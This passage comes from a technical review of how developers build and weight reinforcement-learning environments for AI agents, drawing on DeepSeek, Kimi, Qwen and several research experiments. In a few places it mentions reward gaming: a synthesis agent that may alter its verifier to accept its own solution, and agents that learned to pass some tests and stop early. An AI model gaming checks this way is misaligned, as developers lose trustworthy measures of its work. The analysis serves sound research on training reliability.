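|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59.0% | Real | Synthetic |
| Code | 24,667 | 28.9% | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
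| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 6.9% | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| General | 4,417 | 5.2% | Synthetic | Synthetic |

"Real" environments use an actual web search service, programming tools or Jupyter notebooks, which run code in small steps. None of the prompts for these environments came from DeepSeek-AI's users.

DeepSeek-AI summarises the data as over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but the prompts are spread unevenly. The 1,827 synthetic environments contain only the 4,417 general tasks, about 2.4 each. The search tasks, which make up more than half of the total, share much the same tools.

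The number of environments also depends on what counts as one. DeepSeek-AI says elsewhere in the report that it built "tens of thousands" of environments for code tasks, because each software problem has its own repository, dependencies and tests. Counted this way, V3.2 had more than ten times as many environments as the summary suggests. Counting by rules and tools instead might give one programming environment with many starting states. The best count is probably in between, because repositories share a command line but differ in how their programs build and run.

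DeepSeek-AI doesn't publish how often it sampled each kind of task during training. If it sampled every agent task equally often, failing every task in an average synthetic environment would lower the mean success rate by about 0.003 percentage points. Failing every task in all 1,827 synthetic environments would lower it by 5.2 points, and failing every search task would lower it by 59 points. The synthetic environments probably had even less weight in the whole run, because the same reinforcement-learning stage also included reasoning problems and training on human preferences.

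A tiny weight does little harm if the model can recognise and master every environment. Tool descriptions in the prompt help the model recognise environments, but not if the descriptions leave out the behaviour that matters, such as how a system handles a repeated request.

### How DeepSeek-AI builds a synthetic environment

A language-model agent builds the general environments. Given a category of work, such as planning a trip, it uses a command line and a search tool to collect data from the internet or generate it, and stores the data in a database. Then it writes the environment's tools, each as a separate function. In the published trip-planning example, 14 tools look up information, such as the hotels in a city or the weather on a given day, and a fifteenth submits the finished itinerary.

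Next, the agent writes a simple task and two Python functions, one to solve the task and one to verify the solution. The solution function can call the tools and do calculations, but it can't read the database directly. A working solution therefore shows that the tools provide everything the task requires. If the verifier rejects the solution, the agent rewrites either function until the solution passes.

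The agent then makes the task harder over repeated rounds. In each round it updates both functions, and it adds new tools if the existing ones are no longer enough. The Hangzhou itinerary, whose meal budget depends on the hotel price, came from this process.

This procedure makes solutions easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier is right. The same agent writes the request, the solution and the verifier, and it may change the verifier to accept the solution. If it misreads the request, the solution and the verifier can contain the same mistake and still agree.

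None of the fourteen trip-planning lookup tools changes anything, so the model can safely repeat any call after an error. Training in this environment therefore can't teach the model to check for an existing booking before it tries again, which matters in real booking systems. Some of the other 1,826 environments may contain tools that change records, but having many environments doesn't ensure it.

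For its real coding environments, DeepSeek-AI mined millions of pairs of reported problems and proposed fixes from GitHub. An agent installed the software needed to run each project. DeepSeek-AI kept an environment only if the fix made at least one failing test pass without making any passing test fail. The resulting tasks cover several languages, including Python, Java, C++ and PHP.

To create search tasks, DeepSeek-AI had one agent choose obscure subjects from web pages, explore them and write questions with reference answers. Several other agents, with different model versions and instructions, then tried to answer the questions. DeepSeek-AI kept a question only if another agent confirmed that the reference answer was right and that all of these agents' answers were wrong. It also added some older prompts for which searching was useful, and scored the responses against written criteria.

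### Keeping tasks that succeed once in 100 attempts

The synthesis agent produced thousands of combinations of environment, tools, task and verifier. DeepSeek-AI ran reinforcement learning on them and kept only those where at least one of 100 attempts succeeded (a non-zero pass@100). This left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks.

If a model succeeds on a task with probability $p$ at each independent attempt, the task survives the filter with probability

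$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

A task with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of surviving, and one with a 0.1% success rate has about a 10% chance. Surviving tasks can still be hard to learn from. With 16 attempts per prompt, as in R1's training, a task with a 1% success rate would produce at least one success in only 15% of groups, and the rewards in the other groups would provide no learning signal for GRPO.

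The filter removes many faulty tasks, such as those whose verifier enforces a condition that the request doesn't mention. It doesn't remove a task just because its verifier accepts wrong answers, since accepting them raises the success rate.

It also removes some sound tasks. Every task came with a solution that passed the verifier, so a task that the model failed 100 times may have been solvable but too difficult. Such a task has a regret close to 1, the maximum for a pass-or-fail reward. An objective that minimised the largest regret would concentrate on these tasks, although GRPO can't learn from them until an attempt succeeds. A worst-case score over the remaining environments would therefore leave out those where the model never succeeded.

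DeepSeek-AI tested the difficulty of the synthetic tasks on a random sample of 50. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the preceding experimental model, solved 12% at the first attempt and 26% within four attempts. GPT-5, the strongest of the three models tested from other developers, solved 62% and 82%. So most of the tasks were solvable but hard for the model DeepSeek-AI was trying to improve.

The search filter selects for difficult questions because it keeps only those that the other agents answered wrongly. The general filter discards tasks that the model never solves, so it selects for easier ones. Neither filter amounts to a worst-case objective, because neither reweights environments during training.

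### What DeepSeek-AI means by robustness in V3.2

DeepSeek-AI writes that a diverse set of reinforcement-learning tasks is "crucial for enhancing model robustness", but doesn't define robustness there or say which changes the model should withstand. In the summary of *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it credits its synthetic data with better generalisation and more robust instruction-following in complex environments.

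The evidence for this is mean scores on benchmarks whose tools and environments were not used in the reinforcement learning, and an experiment in which training on the synthetic tasks alone improved scores on three agent benchmarks. Both support the claim that the training transfers to new environments on average, but they don't measure how well the model does in the environment where it performs worst.

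The objective doesn't target that environment either. DeepSeek-AI first trained separate specialists, then combined reasoning, agent work and human preferences in a single stage. It reports that the single stage balanced performance across domains and avoided the loss of earlier skills that often occurs when a model learns in several stages. The published formula is still an average over prompts, so the balance came from the composition of the training mixture.

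### DeepSeek-V4: specialists and a different average

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. It used GRPO to train specialists in domains such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction-following. The final model then learned from more than ten of them by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

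Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the final model's predictions are from that specialist's on text the final model has generated. The weight $w_i$ typically depends on the specialist's importance. The objective is again an average, but of differences from specialists instead of rewards in environments. A worst-case version would minimise the largest difference. Even that would only guarantee that the final model is close to every specialist, and a specialist can fail in some environments within its domain.

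V4 also changed which tasks could be included in the training mixture. For tasks without a simple verifier, DeepSeek-AI stopped using the reward models that had limited R1's general training to 400 steps. Instead, the model being trained also scores attempts against written criteria, and it is trained with reinforcement learning to improve its judgements. DeepSeek-AI describes the resulting scores as highly robust. Here "robust" means that the judge is reliable, which is one of the requirements for adding more kinds of tasks without rewarding bad answers.

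DeepSeek-AI's V4 report describes its sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents act during training. A single cluster runs hundreds of thousands at once, ranging from simple function calls to complete virtual machines with any operating system. The infrastructure can therefore support very different environments, but the report's post-training sections don't give the number of tasks or environments used.

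The report cites two benchmarks with a wide range of tools as evidence that V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, generalises beyond DeepSeek-AI's own frameworks. V4-Pro scored 73.6% on MCPAtlas and 51.8% on Toolathlon, which are good results relative to the other models in the comparison. Both scores are averages, so consistent failure with a few of the tools could go unnoticed.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: building environments from failures

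*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) contains DeepSeek-AI's strongest claim about training data. It attributes essentially all of the observed gains to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its synthetic data and environments, and introduces no new post-training algorithm.

That claim is hard to check from the published results. On DeepSWE v1.1, a software-engineering benchmark, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash. But DeepSeek-AI's claim concerns only post-training, and the newer model also has a different architecture, almost twice as many parameters in its main network and a new pre-training corpus that includes images. Within post-training, scale, diversity and verifiability improved together, and the amount of reinforcement learning also increased. To isolate the effect of diversity, a developer would have to hold the number of tasks and the computing budget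 fixed while varying the number of environments.

The new environments are based on actual use, unlike the tasks for V3.2. DeepSeek-AI asked employees and outside partners to use the model in their routine work and, if they wished, share the records. It used the software interfaces in those records to build imitations of common business applications and more specialised internal systems. The imitations have the same input formats, output structures and restrictions on what a user can do as the real tools.

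Employees also submitted cases in which the model failed, and the pipeline rebuilds the tools and conditions of those cases for the model to practise on. This resembles worst-case training in one respect, because failures determine where new training data are added. In the earlier booking example, raising the share of rare systems from 5% to 11% made the safe policy best on average. Collecting failures can have the same effect without changing the objective. But people must encounter and report a failure first, so the method can't help with a system that nobody has tried.

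For coding environments, DeepSeek-AI used work sessions from employees and partners as well as popular public repositories. It selected sessions that were very complex or had gone badly. Several agents then divided up the construction:

1. One agent checks that the project can run in an isolated container and that a program can verify the result. It chooses a starting point and writes down what a successful change must do and what it must leave working.
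2. A second agent installs the software, writes the tests and removes anything that would reveal the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task. An independent inspector then reviews the environment and their attempts for factual errors, mismatches between tests and instructions, and ways to cheat.
4. If the inspector finds a fault, a repair agent fixes it and adjusts requirements that are too easy or too hard. The task then goes through inspection again.

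DeepSeek-AI also rechecks tasks when they appear in new training runs, because new attempts may reveal new faults. This is much more thorough than filtering by pass rate, and it would suit worst-case training, which needs cleaner environments. But the requirement for automatic verification excludes some projects before training starts, and those projects may include kinds of work that customers care about.

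### How the mixture changes during training

Even a complete list of tasks wouldn't show how much weight each environment gets in training. In V4.1-Flash's training, the model starts new attempts while older ones are still running. Short attempts finish first and can dominate the early updates. DeepSeek-AI limits how many attempts from each dataset run at once, and can discard some short attempts that finish early. These controls change each environment's share of the training objective, so that share depends partly on how long the environment's tasks take.

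In the final stage, the model learns from more than 40 specialists. DeepSeek-AI monitors the model's abilities during training and may adjust the mixture of datasets, the limits on each dataset and the choice of specialists. Always giving more weight to the weakest domain would be close to doing group DRO by hand, but DeepSeek-AI doesn't report such a rule, so the adjustments could serve other purposes. The formal objective remains an average.

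V4.1-Flash's training also varies the harness. Some runs combine several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, while others combine OpenCode, Pi and two modes of DeepSeek-AI's own harness. DeepSeek-AI merges the parameters of models from different runs and starts new runs from the merged model. The model's performance kept improving with more training, both in a single harness and in mixtures of harnesses.

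Here DeepSeek-AI more clearly describes a robust model as one that keeps working when another harness changes its instructions, tools and way of managing earlier messages. DeepSeek-AI tested eight harness configurations and calls the results "consistent with" the diversity of its training data, which is a more cautious claim than saying that diversity caused them. Some of the tested harnesses had also appeared in training.

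### Kimi: real, synthetic and visual environments

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has also widened the training of its Kimi models from one version to the next. For *Kimi K2* (2025), it built a large pipeline to synthesise agent data, then ran a joint reinforcement-learning stage in real and synthetic environments. Synthetic environments are easier to vary and reset, while real ones expose the model to genuine tool errors and delays. In the report's summary, Moonshot credits this interaction with improving the model's capabilities.

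*Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds joint reinforcement learning on text and images, intended to make each improve the other. This can also count as environmental breadth, because a screenshot of a booking page and a text listing of the same page give the agent different observations under the same rules. K2.5 can also divide complex work among several agents running in parallel, so how the agents coordinate can vary too.

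*Kimi K3* (2026) makes the claim about robustness more explicitly. Moonshot trained K3 with reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding work at several levels of reasoning effort. According to the abstract, this enables "compositional generalization and robust long-horizon execution". Compositional generalisation means combining familiar skills in new ways, and long-horizon execution means completing work that takes many steps. A model with robust long-horizon execution could stay on course for hours in a familiar system and still fail quickly in an unfamiliar one.

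K3 seems to have moved away from one joint training stage, as DeepSeek-V4 did. Published research notes on *Kimi K3* describe nine specialists, divided by domain and reasoning effort, that are distilled into a final model. Nine would match one specialist for each combination of the three domains in the abstract and the low, high and maximum effort modes that Kimi (2026) announced at launch.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter article by codepointer, reports that K3's agent training used 51 million sandboxes, the largest number in these accounts. This total doesn't measure how diverse the training was. If each attempt needs a fresh sandbox, 51 million sandboxes could mean 3.2 million tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 32,000 tasks with 1,600 attempts each over the course of training. In either case, we still wouldn't know how many distinct environments there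 were.

None of the three Kimi reports mentions a worst-case objective in its abstract. K3's abstract also lists changes in architecture, data and infrastructure as sources of large improvements, so the model's benchmark results can't show how much of its reliability came from varied reinforcement learning.

### Qwen, KAT-Coder and K2-Horizon: breadth by domain

Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes a general reinforcement-learning stage with more than 20 tasks. Alibaba uses "task" for a type of work with its own scoring criteria, such as following instructions or producing a required format. Each type can contain many prompts, so Qwen3's training set was not necessarily tiny compared with V3.2's 85,000 tasks. The figure shows how many types of work the model was trained on, but not how many different systems it acted in.

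Other developers describe the breadth of their training mainly by listing the specialist models they trained. The Chinese company Kuaishou trained five for the coding model in its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026): software engineering, web development, terminal use, web search and general work. It then combined them through distillation. Kuaishou says it scaled reinforcement learning in three directions: task complexity, alignment with the user's intent, and generalisation across harnesses (the software around the model). Its infrastructure runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. As with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kuaishou emphasises variety in harnesses as well as in tasks.

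*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models, not to be confused with Kimi K2. Its developers trained separate models for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction-following, then merged the parameters. They acknowledge that training on all domains together lets a skill from one help immediately in others. They still preferred specialists because they warn that, in joint training, unequal learning signals can improve some domains at the expense of others and failures in one domain can spread.

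When training maximizes the average score across tasks, a gain in search can outweigh a loss in instruction-following. Training a separate specialist model for each domain removes that trade-off during reinforcement learning, though it may return when the developer merges the specialists. The same problem also remains within each domain, since a search specialist can still improve on common websites while getting worse on rare ones.

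### Comparing the recipes

The reports describe breadth in units that don't convert into one another:

| Report | Published description of breadth | How training combines it | Benefit claimed or sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 146,000 listed prompts, mostly questions with a single answer | Reasoning first, general prompts in the last 400 steps | Reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness |
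| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 85,267 agent tasks, including 4,417 in 1,827 synthetic environments | Specialists, then one mixed stage | Robustness and generalisation |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes | Distillation from more than ten specialists | Generalisation beyond internal frameworks |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Imitations of business software, code repositories and several harnesses | Merged training runs, then distillation from over 40 specialists | Robustness to a change of harness |
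| *Kimi K2* | Real and synthetic environments | One joint stage | Better capabilities |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Text and images | Joint training on both | Each improves the other |
| *Kimi K3* | Three domains at several effort levels | Specialists, then distillation | Combining skills and robust long work |
| *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* | Five domains | Specialists, then distillation | Generalisation across harnesses |
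| *K2-Horizon* | Five domains | Specialists, then merged parameters | Avoiding unstable and unequal learning |

A higher number in one row therefore doesn't mean that a model was trained in more varied conditions. V4.1-Flash may well have been trained on more kinds of business software than V3.2, and its pipeline was designed to produce them, but readers can't compare the two from the published figures. The most useful figures would be the number of environments that differ in their rules or responses and the share of training that each received.

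Reports give results for separate environments even less often than they give such counts. DeepSeek-AI gives three domain scores for V3.2 on τ²-bench and a score for each harness with V4.1-Flash. For the synthetic environments in V3.2's training, it gives success rates on a sample of 50 tasks. Even if every task came from a different environment, the sample would cover fewer than 3% of the 1,827 environments, and the model could fail completely in several of the sampled ones without the average showing it. A list of success rates sorted from lowest to highest would be more informative, particularly if it covered environments left out of training.

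V3.2's data would also be difficult to use for worst-case training, because each synthetic environment has only about 2.4 tasks on average. Repeated attempts could measure success on those tasks precisely, but two or three tasks are a poor sample of what a customer might ask of a booking system. Even the smallest Waterbirds group, where group DRO generalised worst, contained 56 images. To train on the worst-case environment, a developer would probably need more tasks in each environment or a way to group environments that behave alike.

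## Experiments that vary the number of environments

In developers' reports, the data, architecture and amount of training all change from one model to the next. Several research groups have run smaller experiments that mainly vary the training environments. Average scores usually rise with the number or variety of environments, though the gains tend to shrink as more are added. The published results are mostly averages or category scores, so they show little about performance in the worst environment.

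Adding environments usually also increases the number of tasks and the amount of training. Suppose a developer trains one copy of the travel agent on ten booking systems and another on 100, with 100 trips in each system. The second copy gets ten times as many trips and, if it practises each trip equally often, ten times as much training. If it scores better, the cause could be the extra systems, the extra trips or the extra training. To isolate variety, the developer could give both copies 1,000 trips and the same number of attempts, but spread the trips over ten systems for one copy and 100 for the other. The second copy would then get only ten trips per system, so the comparison would show whether variety helps more than extra practice in each system.

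### The same number of problems in one environment or four

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, ran a comparison of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B Base, an Alibaba model with eight billion parameters, on 20,000 synthetic programming problems. In one run, all 20,000 came from a single environment. In the other, 5,000 came from each of four:

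- Induction shows the model examples of inputs and outputs and asks for a function that fits them. This was the environment in the single-environment run.
- Deduction gives a function and an input, and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives a function and an output, and asks for an input that produces it.
- Fuzzing gives a function and a test of its behaviour, and asks for a valid input that makes the test fail.

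They tested both models on 454 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and on two sets of mathematics problems. The four-environment model did clearly better in mathematics, which neither training run had included. In programming, it solved slightly fewer problems on the first attempt but more within ten attempts (pass@10). Only the single-environment model overfitted to easy programming problems, which hurt its results on medium ones.

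Both models were trained on the same number of problems, so a larger dataset can't explain the difference. This makes the experiment the best evidence here that variety itself helps. However, the four-environment model was trained on 15,000 fewer induction problems, the kind closest to ordinary programming puzzles, and it was slightly worse than the narrower model at programming on the first attempt.

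The experiment doesn't show that any four environments are better than any one. Deduction and abduction require the model to trace a calculation step by step, which may help with mathematics regardless of how many other environments there are. A run with 20,000 deduction problems would test this. Sancaktar and colleagues found similar benefits for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but they compared the four environments with 25,000 real contest problems, so both the number and the source of the problems differed.

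Adding more problems of the same kind helped much less. Qwen3-8B Base still stopped improving early with 81,000 real contest problems instead of 25,000. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the original 25,000, without increasing the amount of training, gave better results on most of the programming measures than using the 81,000 real ones.

The variety of examples a model is trained on before reinforcement learning also affects how much it gains from its training environments. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. They first fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on a narrow set of about 13,600 worked examples, and another on a set of similar size sampled from a much wider range of sources. The two models scored about the same on average across four benchmarks. After reinforcement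 learning in the same environments, the model that had started with varied examples was well ahead.

### From one to 256 kinds of puzzle

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) removed the limit on the number of problems by generating them with programs. Its suite has 400 environments, each with a text template, a problem generator and a verifier. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers; in others, it has to solve a Sudoku or integrate a function. The model writes a single answer and can't run code. By the definitions used so far, these environments are closer to 400 kinds of task than to 400 booking systems, because the model has no tools to learn and its actions change nothing.

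Each environment has its own difficulty level, which rises as the model improves. In sorting, for example, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level 0. After the model has made at least 128 attempts at the highest level reached so far, the program checks its success rate there and adds the next level if the rate is 90% or higher. New problems come in equal proportions from the four highest levels reached, so the easiest ones eventually drop out. Training samples all environments equally often.

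Adaptive difficulty aims to avoid problems that the model always or never solves. With a narrow fixed range of difficulty, the model soon mastered every problem and stopped learning. With a very wide range, only a small share of the problems were useful. In joint training on 256 environments, a fixed range of levels 0 to 20 gave worse results than adaptive difficulty, even though it included every level that the adaptive runs reached.

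Zeng and colleagues trained models on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. The smallest set contained only multiplication, and the set of four added division, a number game and sorting. They used the same training set-up for four models, one with seven billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion. They then tested the models on 50 problems from each of 50 held-out environments. All four models became more accurate with each larger training set. The multiplication program could generate new problems indefinitely, so a shortage of problems doesn't explain why training on it alone did worst.

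However, the choice of environments could explain part of the result. The experiment used only one set of each size, and multiplication may be an unusually poor preparation for the other puzzles. Repeating the experiment with several random sets of each size would separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of which ones were chosen.

The test environments also come from the same suite as the training environments, and some are closely related to ones in the larger training set. The test environments include CountdownClose, SkyscraperPuzzle and MinimumSpanningTree. The set of 256 training environments includes CountdownEqual, SkyscraperSumPuzzle and MinimumSpanningTreeCounting, while the set of 16 has none of these three. Training on more environments may therefore help by making it more likely that some of them resemble the test environments. This benefit would offer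 less protection against a system that resembles nothing in training.

A second experiment used tests from outside the suite. Zeng and colleagues took a model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average over six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead raised it by 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computing time. Training on the new environments clearly transferred to other tasks, but the experiment replaced one dataset with another, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having 400 environments instead of, say, 40.

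### Adding tool environments

The environments in *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) are more like booking systems. Each combines a database with tools that read or change it. There are 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools in total. The researchers varied the number of training environments and averaged the scores in four test domains:

- database tasks from MCP-Mark, a benchmark for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools
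- web search from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)
- conversations with several turns, also from BFCL
- airline customer service from τ²-bench

The average benchmark score rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. It jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then rose more slowly. The benchmarks were built separately from the training environments, so the gains extended to tools and data from outside those environments.

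The rise of 20.1 points probably overstates the effect of adding environments. The score at zero environments equals the average for Qwen3-8B before any of this training. In the main experiments, Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned that model on 40,000 worked examples from a stronger one before starting reinforcement learning. If they did the same here, the first increase from zero environments includes the benefit of those examples. Comparing 10 environments with 1,978 avoids this problem, but they don't say whether they held the number of tasks fixed. Half of the total gain across the four domains also comes from web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%.

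*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a smaller version of this experiment. It trained three sizes of Qwen3 on a full set of 85 tool environments and on random subsets of 50 and 75, with the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each time. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, all three models improved with each larger set, and the gain from 50 to 75 was bigger than the gain from 75 to 85.

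Xu and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second gain would be smaller even if every environment were equally valuable. The number of training conversations probably changed too. The full set has 2,575, and if they are spread evenly, the subset of 50 environments has about 1,500. Fine-tuning supplied more than half of the full set's benefit, raising the 8B model from 41.25% to 46.50% before reinforcement learning raised it to 49.00%. The experiment is good evidence that adding environments and examples together helps, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from environments in reinforcement learning.

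In an experiment with V3.2, DeepSeek-AI varied the kind of environment instead of the number. It ran reinforcement learning only on general tasks in its synthetic environments, starting from a fine-tuned version of the model. Scores rose on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, another benchmark of tool use. V3.2-Exp, whose agent training covered only code and search, did not improve on them. V3.2's data contain far fewer general tasks than code and search tasks, so the number of tasks is unlikely to explain the difference.

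The three benchmarks mainly require an agent to look up and change information with unfamiliar tools, which is more like the general tasks than like fixing a program. Either variety or similarity to the test could therefore plausibly explain the result. DeepSeek-AI could separate the two explanations by training on the same number of general tasks in only a few of its synthetic environments.

### Fewer environments with better verifiers

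More environments don't help if their verifiers reward the wrong behaviour. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces 13,565 terminal environments, each with its own files, instructions and tests, and compares them with several other collections, including CLI-Gym, Endless Terminals, TermiGen, TerminalTraj and SWE-Smith. It trains Qwen3.5-9B on each collection with the same recipe of up to 500 reinforcement learning steps, using eight prompts per step and 32 attempts at each prompt.

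The table shows each collection's size, how evenly it covers nine domains of work (1 is perfectly even), and the model's scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a separate benchmark.

| Training collection | Approximate size | Evenness | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.4 | 20.5 |
| CLI-Gym | 1,500 | 0.28 | 61.6 | 24.6 |
| Endless Terminals | 2,400 | 0.48 | 62.0 | 28.4 |
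| TermiGen | 3,000 | 0.65 | 54.7 | 21.2 |
| TerminalTraj | 5,500 | 0.36 | 52.5 | 15.9 |
| TMax | 13,600 | 1.00 | 65.6 | 29.6 |
| SWE-Smith | 59,000 | 0.15 | 60.2 | 27.3 |

Training on TMax, the most even collection, gave the highest average score on both tests. Otherwise, neither size nor evenness predicts the scores well. Endless Terminals has 4% as many environments as SWE-Smith but did about as well. TerminalTraj is more than twice as large as Endless Terminals, but training on it lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Differences of one or two points on that test, including TMax's lead over Endless Terminals, are within the margin of error.

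Ivison and colleagues inspected the initial TMax environments with a language model, which flagged 76.4% of the verifiers as too weak to ensure a correct solution. In 10.9% of the environments, the starting files gave away the answer. The same model then repaired what it could, and the researchers dropped the tasks it couldn't fix.

Yao and colleagues examined an earlier release with about 15,000 environments and found at least one fault in more than 60% of them. They discarded the faulty ones, along with any that GPT-5.4 failed to solve in two attempts, and kept about 3,500. Their method, RIVER, trains on this smaller set and can also penalise an agent for repeating commands that give it no new information.

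They applied RIVER to models of the same four sizes as in the TMax experiments, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, using the same harness and learning algorithm. On average, reinforcement learning with RIVER produced score gains 106% larger than TMax training had on Terminal-Bench Lite, and 30% larger on version 2.1. If TMax training had raised a score by 5 points, a gain 30% larger would be 6.5 points.

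The comparison has some weaknesses. Yao and colleagues took the TMax scores from the original report but ran their own models in different sandboxes. Ivison and colleagues had found that the choice of sandbox can noticeably affect scores, because slow software installation makes agents run out of time. The filter removed the hardest environments as well as faulty ones. The comparison also used the TMax collection before it was repaired. A better control would be a random sample of 3,500 unfiltered environments, with training and testing in the same sandboxes.

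Even so, removing more than 70% of the environments evidently didn't prevent large gains. This suggests that beyond a few thousand environments, a developer may gain more from checking verifiers than from adding more environments. It doesn't show that variety is unimportant, because the remaining 3,500 environments still covered eight domains.

Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Sancaktar and colleagues compared training on 3,036 problems of medium difficulty with training on the same number of problems of mixed difficulty. The medium set did as well or better overall, because easy problems dominated learning in the mixture. Xu and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3-8B trained with different environment generators. With 85, 191 and 526 environments, the models averaged 33.4%, 32.7% and 28.7% across four benchmarks, compared with 29.2% for the original model. The number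 of environments alone therefore predicts little, though the decline doesn't show that more environments cause harm, because the generators and training methods also differed.

### What happens to the weakest category

The experiments differ in what they hold fixed, where their tests come from and how much they reveal about weak spots.

| Experiment | What stays the same | Source of the test | Detail below the overall average |
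|---|---|---|---|
| Sancaktar and colleagues | Model and 20,000 problems | Separate benchmarks | Easy, medium and hard programming problems |
| Zeng and colleagues, nested sets | Models and training set-up | Same suite, 50 held-out environments | None for separate test environments |
| Dong and colleagues | No stated limit on tasks | Separate benchmarks | Four domains |
| Xu and colleagues | Models and training procedure | Separate benchmark | Categories for the full set only |
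| DeepSeek-AI, V3.2 | Little, since the comparison uses two separate models | Separate benchmarks | Three benchmark scores |
| Ivison and colleagues | Model, recipe and maximum steps | Separate benchmarks | Two benchmark scores |
| Yao and colleagues, RIVER against TMax | Model sizes, harness and algorithm | Separate benchmarks | Two benchmark scores |
| Yao and colleagues, fewer domains | Starting model | Same collection, held-out tasks | Eight categories |

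Training can appear to help or hurt depending on where the evaluation tasks come from. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues rewarded agents for passing some of the tests in TermiGen's environments. Scores improved on held-out tasks from the same collection but fell on separate benchmarks, apparently because the agents had learned to satisfy some of the tests and stop early.

Success varied among Zeng and colleagues' training environments. After 400 steps, the highest difficulty level ranged from 0 to 12, so in some environments the model hadn't yet reached 90% success on the easiest problems. They also have 50 test problems for each of the 50 held-out environments, enough to estimate each environment's success rate to within about 14 percentage points. Listing those rates would show whether training on 256 environments raised the lowest ones or mainly the average.

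Where category scores are available, the weakest category often did much worse than the average. Dong and colleagues report scores in 15 categories for the 8B model trained on their full set of environments. Its mean score was 11.9 points higher than the original Qwen3-8B's, but its score on one set of BFCL's function calls fell from 90.2% to 83.3%, and its browser automation score stayed at 4.0%. The four domains in their scaling experiment gained an average of 19.2 points in the same table, so results from those four alone look better than results from all 15.

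To correct weaknesses directly, Dong and colleagues also tested the trained model on new tasks in a selection of environments, had an agent identify the environments where it did worst, and generated more training tasks for them. Two rounds of this raised a 14B model's BFCL average from 52.4% to 55.8% and its score on database tasks from 29.5% to 38.1%. DeepSeek-AI similarly used reported failures in training V4.1-Flash. Dong and colleagues give only benchmark scores, which don't show whether performance in the weak environments caught up with the others. They also don't compare the method with an equal amount of extra training on randomly chosen tasks.

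In *EnvFactory*, the 8B model's overall average rose by 4.2 points, but its success rate in τ²-bench's telecom domain fell by 8.8 points, from 25 of 114 tasks to 15. Fine-tuning caused the drop, and reinforcement learning recovered one task. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning raised the same model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 41.3% to 44.4% but lowered its τ²-bench average from 32.3% to 29.1%.

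Yao and colleagues provide the most useful category scores because they varied the breadth of training and tested every category each time. They divided their filtered environments into eight domains and trained on two, four, six or all eight. The two-domain run covered debugging and system administration and used only about 800 environments.

| Training domains | Overall gain | Smallest gain in a category | Lowest category score |
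|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | +21.5 | +8.2, building software | 40.6%, security |
| Six | +22.9 | 0.0, text | 43.8%, security |
| Four | +21.3 | +4.3, debugging | 40.6%, security |
| Two | +16.9 | +8.7, debugging | 45.9%, building software |

Going from four domains to eight barely changed the average score. The two-domain model had the lowest average but the highest score in its worst category. If this pattern were reliable, it would mean broader training had improved the average without improving the worst case.

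The test is too small to show that narrow training is better for the weakest category, but it also gives no sign that adding domains helped that category. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 362 tasks, including nine in text and 32 in security. The six-domain model's smallest gain was 0.0 points, in text, and one more success there would have raised its gain in that category to 11.1 points. In security, the two-domain model solved two more tasks than the eight-domain model.

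The two-domain model also improved in all six domains it hadn't trained on. Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as inspecting a system before acting and abandoning an approach that isn't working, while earlier training supplies the specific skills. In their data, such habits predicted success much better than the particular skills an agent used. Checking for an existing booking before trying again is one such habit, so an agent might learn it from a few systems and apply it in many. But when the researchers rewarded agents for checking their work before finishing, the agents checked more often without solving more tasks.

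## Experiments on training domains together or separately

A model's average score can rise while its performance in one domain falls, because training on one domain can undo what the model has learned in another. To prevent this, some developers train one model on all domains together, while others train a specialist model for each domain and then combine the specialists. In controlled comparisons, the two approaches produce similar average scores but sometimes very different scores in a single domain.

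### Interference and forgetting

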